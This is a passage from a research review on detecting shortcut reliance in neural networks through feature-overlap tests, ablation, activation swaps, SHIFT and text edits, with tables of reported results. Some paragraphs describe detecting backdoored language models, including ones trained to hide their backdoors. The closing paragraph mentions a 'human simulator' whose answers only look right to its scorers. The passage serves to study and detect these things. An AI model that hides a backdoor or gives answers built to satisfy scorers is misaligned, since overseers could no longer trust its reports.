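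Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with a larger model and correct answers in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. The original training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably included the questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test. Further training that rewarded random or incorrect answers still raised the model's score on the test. Yan and colleagues argue that this training made the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

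They copied activity from the further-trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how often this produced the right answer. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. From this and other measurements, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to it. The earlier layers also gave high scores, so the evidence for singling out those three is less direct. Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no sign of having memorised the test, did not have the same pattern.

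If many memorised answers use a common trigger, they could share some units even when the answers are stored separately. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement for word-for-word memorisation, in which a very small circuit triggers recall and storage may be spread through the model. Attribution would show more overlap between memorised questions if it picked up the shared trigger, and less if it picked up the separate storage.

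Yan and colleagues didn't test whether the same features or neurons recurred from question to question. Finding the same layers doesn't show that they did, because ordinary answers pass through those layers too. All the questions were about mathematics, and nobody has tested whether questions on unrelated subjects share a trigger.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In most of these cases, the researchers knew or suspected what the shortcut was before they looked for it. An overlap test would be most useful when nobody knows or suspects what it is. Most of the evidence on finding unsuspected shortcuts comes from *input attribution*, which scores words or pixels instead of internal units.

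In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models on data with planted shortcuts and tested whether three kinds of explanation could reveal them. One scored parts of the input, one scored human concepts, and one ranked training examples by their influence. None was effective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, like a blurred background. The input scores could also suggest a shortcut in a model that didn't have one.

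The overlap test avoids part of this problem because nobody has to recognise the shortcut first, but it still needs a reference model to catch false alarms. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) made a similar comparison, measuring how much explanations differed between models with and without a planted shortcut. It argued that some explanations may reveal an unknown shortcut after all.

More recent detection rates look much better. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that use both a picture and a text. For each answer, they generated small edits to the picture and text that would change the prediction, and used these to calculate how much the picture, the text and their combination had contributed. They then flagged answers where this balance was unusual compared with other inputs.

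Two of the three planted shortcuts were for handwritten digits: a small marker in the corner of the picture and an extra line of text. The third was a hospital's mark on medical images. The table shows the share of inputs flagged at three thresholds, from strict to loose.

| Input | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, marker in picture | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
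| Digits, line of text | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| Medical images, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Medical images, hospital mark | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

At the middle threshold, the method caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But each group contained at most 15 inputs, and with only 25 clean inputs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%. Hasić and colleagues also kept only cases in which the model followed the shortcut against the other evidence. A shortcut that agrees with the rest of the input, as it would on questions the model answers correctly, might change the balance less.

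These rates don't apply to the overlap test, which works in nearly the opposite way. Hasić and colleagues look for answers that are unusual for the model, so their method suits rare shortcuts. The planted shortcuts appeared in only 2% to 6% of the training data, and the researchers warn that a common shortcut may look typical and escape detection. The overlap test picks out whatever is typical of the model's answers, so it is more likely to catch a common shortcut than a rare one. It could be useful to run both methods.

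*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag answers that come from an abnormal internal process. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used internal features to detect when language models were behaving differently from how they behaved on normal training examples. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

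*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead measures how well a set of trusted examples can explain a model's answer. On a standard collection of backdoored image models, the method had an average effectiveness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also improved on earlier methods for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models trained to hide them. If the model also used a shortcut on the trusted examples, those examples could explain its other shortcut answers well, in which case the method would not flag them.

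### The nearest comparison with a clean model

*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) is the closest published comparison of shortcut models with clean ones. The researchers trained networks on datasets that differed in the proportion of examples for which a shortcut worked. In one experiment, networks sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and most of the low digits were green and most of the high ones red. In another, models judged whether film reviews were positive, using data in which words such as "good" and "awful" indicated the answer.

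The researchers then measured the networks' activity in two ways. *Entropy* is higher when a neuron's activity varies more across examples. *Mutual information* is higher when one neuron's activity reveals more about another's. Networks trained with a more reliable shortcut did worse on examples where it no longer worked, and they had lower entropy and higher mutual information. Entropy fell particularly sharply when the shortcut worked for every training example. Networks that had to memorise individual examples instead had high entropy and low mutual information.

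The results were less clear for shortcuts the researchers had not planted. They compared models that predict people's occupations from short biographies, where a person's gender can give a clue. The model trained on the original data had the lowest entropy, as expected, but entropy did not consistently distinguish between models trained on different corrected versions of the data. Mutual information tracked the amount of gender information in the models more closely. In a test with pictures of animals, entropy was lower when each animal usually appeared in one setting than when the settings were balanced.

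This result supports the idea that a shortcut can make a network's activity more uniform and that memorisation can make it more varied. The researchers could see the difference on ordinary, unlabelled examples like those in the training data, so they did not need to build special tests on which the shortcut fails.

It doesn't establish that the overlap test works. Mutual information compares different neurons on the same examples, whereas the overlap test measures whether the same features contribute to different answers. A neuron can also be active without affecting the answer. And each network had only one task, so even a clean network would be expected to process its examples in similar ways.

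Bansal and colleagues therefore used matched models but didn't ask them unrelated questions, while Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did both but didn't compute attributions or overlap scores. No one has yet measured the overlap test's detection rate or false-alarm rate. Doing so would require giving unrelated questions to several models with a planted shortcut and several matched models without one, then attributing each answer separately.

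## Testing whether the shared features decide the answers

Suppose the overlap test finds five features that recur across unrelated questions in the suspect model but not in the reference model. Those features may still have little effect on the answers. Li and Subramani, for example, removed recurring features from Gemma-2-2B without lowering its accuracy on one task. A tester therefore has to change the features and see how the model then answers.

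### Why switching the features off is not enough

The simplest intervention is to subtract the features' contribution from the residual stream and let the model carry on from there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives the formula:

new activity = old activity − sum of (each feature's activity × its direction)

If every answer then goes wrong, the features may be a shortcut, or they may be general-purpose answer-format features that the model needs to name any option. The specificity gap that Li and Subramani measured doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because both kinds of feature matter to every question.

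If removing the features doesn't change the answers, the model may still have been using a shortcut. It may have a second way to reach the same answers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for the Dallas question. The tester may also have removed too little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing one feature throughout an image barely affected a classifier, even though the features picked out parts of the image that mattered to it. Removing all the recurring features together is a better test.

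Researchers usually compare the result with removing the same number of random features. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the 50 most important features lowered a classifier's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. This is an easy control to beat, because most random features are inactive on any given question and removing them does nothing. A stricter set of controls would be:

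- random units of the same type, from the same layers, that are active on the same questions and have about the same total attribution
- an equally influential set of features that recur in both models, such as those for answer format
- the same features in the reference model, if the two models share a dictionary
- the original features again, fixed at their average activity on ordinary text instead of at zero

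Even with these controls, ablation tests only the prediction that an answer will change. A prediction of which answer the model will give instead is much less likely to come true by chance.

### Swapping the features between two questions

One way to get such a prediction is activation patching, with a different question as the source of the new values. Suppose the suspected shortcut is to pick the longest option, and the model answers these two questions correctly:

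| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which metal is liquid at room temperature? | iron | **mercury** | gold | tin |
| Who was the first Roman emperor? | Nero | Titus | Trajan | **Augustus** |

The tester records the values of the shared features on both questions, then runs the model on the metal question again, replacing those values with the ones from the emperor question. If these features indicate which option is longest, the answer should change from B to D, even though tin is solid at room temperature. The reverse swap should change the answer to the emperor question from Augustus to Titus. A model that works out each answer should keep answering B on the metal question, because it still has its features for metals and melting points.

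The tester should report how often the swap changes the model's answer to the other question's letter, using only pairs of questions whose right answers are different letters. A swap that only damages the model could leave it guessing, and a guess among four letters would match the other question's answer 25% of the time. A rate of 80% would be hard to explain as damage. The tester should swap values only at positions that both questions have, such as the option letters and the final token.

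However, every model needs some way to write the letter it has chosen, so features that make the model write "D" would pass this test even in a model with no shortcut. Similarly, in Rana's experiments, moving a model's state to the region for another answer changed the answer. The tester can separate writing an answer from choosing it by numbering the emperor question's options from 1 to 4 and keeping the metal question's letters.

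| Answer to the metal question after the swap | Likely role of the swapped features |
|---|---|
| B | They don't determine the choice |
| 2 | They determine whether the model writes a letter or a number |
| 4 | They write out an answer the model has already chosen |
| D | They indicate which option to choose |

Even an answer of D isn't conclusive, because a model could work out the history properly and then record "the fourth option is right" in features it uses for every multiple-choice question. If the swap also works in the reference model, the features are probably general-purpose. If it works only in the suspect model, they are more likely to be a shortcut, but the tester still needs to find out what makes the model choose the fourth option.

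For related questions, such as those about Dallas and Oakland, the tester can also leave the shared features alone and swap the ones that differ. A model should then name the other state's capital if it works out its answers, but not if it relies on a shared shortcut. Gemma-2-2B usually named the other capital when Birardi and Paulo exchanged the features for two states.

### Questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

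To find out what determines the model's choice, the tester can change the question so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If option D in the metal question becomes "stainless steel", the right answer is still B, but D is now the longest option. A model that picks the longest option should answer D, and a model that knows about metals should answer B.

This part of the test needs no access to the model's internals, but it makes ablation much more informative because the two explanations now predict opposite changes in accuracy. Switching off a shortcut should make the model more accurate on these questions, provided it can also work out the answer, while switching off general-purpose machinery should make it less accurate. If the model has never learned the chemistry, it may only start guessing once the shortcut is off, so the tester should also record how often its answer matches the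 shortcut's, which should fall towards chance.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, measured how closely models follow a shortcut once it stops working. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each number. In training, some signal elsewhere in the calculation always equalled the answer. In one version, the model had to add two numbers. The first was the last digit of z⁴, where z was the result of an earlier step, and the researchers chose the second so that the sum always ended in z. If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, so the first number is 1 and the second is 2. A model could skip the addition and copy the 3. At test time the second number was random. If it was 5, the right answer was 6, but copying would still give 3.

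The researchers compared two kinds of model. Chain-of-thought models wrote the whole calculation as one text and could look back at all of it. Recursive models solved each step in a separate text, so they could not see the signal. When the signal held, the chain-of-thought models got at least 99.7% of new expressions right. The table shows the results when it did not hold, with 300 expressions for each signal.

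| Signal that equalled the answer in training | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Answers that followed the signal | Recursive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an earlier step | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number hidden in an intermediate step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
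| Sum of the positions of zeros | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer came at an even position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The answer is a digit in the first five versions, so an arbitrary wrong answer would match the signal only about one time in ten. The last version has true-or-false answers, so every wrong answer counts as following the signal, but an accuracy of 9.7% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

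Yang and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal features. Their models could serve as positive controls for the attribution and intervention steps, since the shortcut in each is known. But the models couldn't provide a full trial of the overlap test, because all the questions are arithmetic. The paper's theory also suggests a version of the disagreement test for when the shortcut is unknown. The tester keeps everything the answer should depend on and changes everything else. If the answer changes, the model is relying on something it shouldn't.

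### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-known example of ablating features in cases where a shortcut and the truth disagree is SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. It also illustrates, on a small scale, the problem of telling apart classifiers that give identical answers.

The researchers trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M to identify people's professions from short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that relied only on gender would be wrong about half of them.

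The classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time. To find out why, the researchers used attribution on the original, ambiguous data to find the 67 features that contributed most to its answers. They read the passages in which each feature was most active and looked at which words it promoted. They judged that 55 of the features concerned gender rather than profession, and switched those off. They then retrained the last step of the classifier on the ambiguous data with those features still off.

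| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers that matched gender | Correct profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 gender features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Gender features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Damage to general-purpose parts of the model can't explain a rise in accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%. After retraining, the classifier was as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although it had never been given a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor.

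Ablation did more harm in the larger Gemma-2-2B. The researchers judged 43 of its 46 features irrelevant, and switching them off almost eliminated the effect of gender. But accuracy on profession rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, because the features also contained information the classifier needed. Retraining raised accuracy to 95.0%. Judging only by accuracy after ablation would have underestimated how much the classifier relied on gender.

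Neurons worked less well. In Pythia-70M, the researchers chose the 55 neurons most responsible for gender using the balanced data, which SHIFT didn't have, but reached only 75.5%. The same neurons also helped to identify the profession.

### What later work found about SHIFT

The biography task is too easy to show that the method is needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeated the Pythia-70M experiment but switched off only ten features, all from just after the model converts words into numbers. These features mostly represent individual words. Accuracy reached 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from switching off all 55. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies worked better than switching off the ten features. Accuracy was 93.7% for a classifier that read the model's first layer and 86.5% for one that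 read the same layer as in the original study.

The post concludes only that this dataset can't validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting words also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas someone reading the 67 features could discover it. But gender features are easy to recognise as irrelevant, and the post's author knew of no study that had tried to separate safety-relevant concepts such as sycophancy and correctness.

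Other researchers have turned SHIFT into a standard test of sparse autoencoders. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model decided which features were irrelevant in place of a person. Its judgements made only a modest difference, since scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025) leaves out the judge altogether and selects the features that contribute most to a classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation recovers:

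score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

The original SHIFT figures for Pythia-70M would give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare ways of training autoencoders, as in *Aligned Training* (2026). A high score shows that a dictionary separates gender from profession when someone already has gender labels, but not that anyone would have found the shortcut without them.

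Building a classifier from features doesn't protect it against shortcuts either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers on eight datasets whose wording, language or subject matter differed from the training data. Classifiers that used autoencoder features often did worse than simple ones trained directly on the model's activity.

### Represented or used

A model *represents* a cue if its internal activity indicates whether the cue is present, and *uses* the cue if the cue changes its answers. A probe can detect a cue that the model represents but doesn't use, so finding gender or option length in a model's activity doesn't establish that the model uses it as a shortcut.

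Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looked for a quick way to tell the two apart. He trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added one of two cues to nearly all the training reviews. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Probes could detect either cue in the models' activity.

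He then compared the direction a probe used to detect the cue with the direction another probe used to detect whether a review was positive:

alignment = |cosine of the angle between the two directions|

An alignment of 0 means the directions are at right angles, so the cue doesn't push the activity towards either answer along that line. An alignment of 1 means they are the same or exactly opposite. The table shows the results when 99% of the training reviews contained the cue.

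| Cue and model | Final alignment | Accuracy lost on reviews without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 0.28 | 30.2 points |
| Capitals, Gemma | 0.23 | 37.4 points |
| Speaker label, Llama | 0.007 | 14.0 points |
| Speaker label, Gemma | 0.009 | 11.5 points |

Singh treats the speaker label as a cue that the models represent without much harm. But the models scored 11 to 14 points lower without it, so they were using it to some extent even though the alignment was close to zero. Low alignment is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a cue.

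He also trained the models with a penalty on alignment. The penalty made almost no difference for the speaker label, but it improved accuracy on reviews without capitals and on a separate task where shared words were the cue. The reported gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four of those comparisons, a surprising coincidence that is a good reason to replicate the result.

A more direct test is to remove features and see whether the answers change. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares the effects of removing the features a probe relies on, the features the model's output is most sensitive to, and a random set of the same size. If removing the probe's features affects the answers no more than removing the random ones, the model represents the cue but probably doesn't use those features to answer.

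### Finding shortcuts by editing the text

A pattern in a dataset can likewise predict the right answer without a model having learned to use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a model uses such a pattern by changing the text instead of the model's internal activity.

The researchers used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. After removing duplicates and faulty code, they kept ten patterns that were strongly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

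They then tested BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, in two stages. The first, a disagreement test, used sentence pairs where the pattern was present but pointed to the wrong label. In the second, GPT-4o made a small edit that removed the pattern without changing how the sentences were related. If the edit reliably lowered the probability of the associated label, they concluded that the model used the pattern. For example, BERT's probability for "follows" fell by about 15 points when an edit left the two sentences with no more than two words in common.

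BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa only six, although both were trained on the same data. So a tester can't tell from the training data alone whether a reference model has a shortcut.

The remaining pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, the strongest association, but failed the check on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't imply that a model uses the pattern. However, they report an average drop of 7.4 points for it, similar to some patterns that passed, and it appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to detect an effect.

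Film reviews served as a control. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" predict whether a review is positive because they express the reviewer's opinion, so replacing them while keeping the opinion shouldn't change the answer of a model that understands the review. None of the 13 patterns the researchers could test had a significant effect.

UNMASK can find only shortcuts that someone could express as a simple check on the text, which excludes most cues of topic or style. Edits can also change more than intended, and in a sample of 100 accepted edits, six of the edited texts no longer had their original label. When a text contained several patterns, the edit removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate each pattern's influence.

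### When internal evidence is worth the cost

Testing behaviour takes much less work than testing overlap. Both need a set of questions and the model's answers, but the overlap test also needs attribution for every answer, at least one reference model and usually a dictionary. A tester who already suspects a particular shortcut should start with questions on which it fails. Štefánik and colleagues did this without writing new questions, by splitting an existing test set into questions that a known shortcut could answer and questions that it couldn't.

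General tests on unfamiliar data are a poor substitute for testing reliance on shortcuts directly. Two of the five outside datasets tested were worse than ordinary test data for ranking models by that reliance. Even a good correlation did not guarantee choosing the right model. The NewsQA ranking had a correlation of 0.75, but its top model could depend on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust one.

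Internal evidence is most useful when nobody yet suspects a particular shortcut. The tester can read the passages that activate the recurring features, guess what cue they share, and write questions on which that cue gives the wrong answer. If the model follows the cue, its behaviour confirms that it uses the shortcut, and the accuracy of the original attribution scores then matters little. If it doesn't, the tester may have misread the features, or the model may represent the cue without using it.

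It can also help when people don't know the right answer in the cases that matter, as with the diamond in the vault. Nobody can score a disagreement test in these cases, because a human simulator's answers look right to the people scoring them. Swaps and comparisons with a reference model are still possible, but they can show only that the same features determine many answers, not that those features represent the truth.
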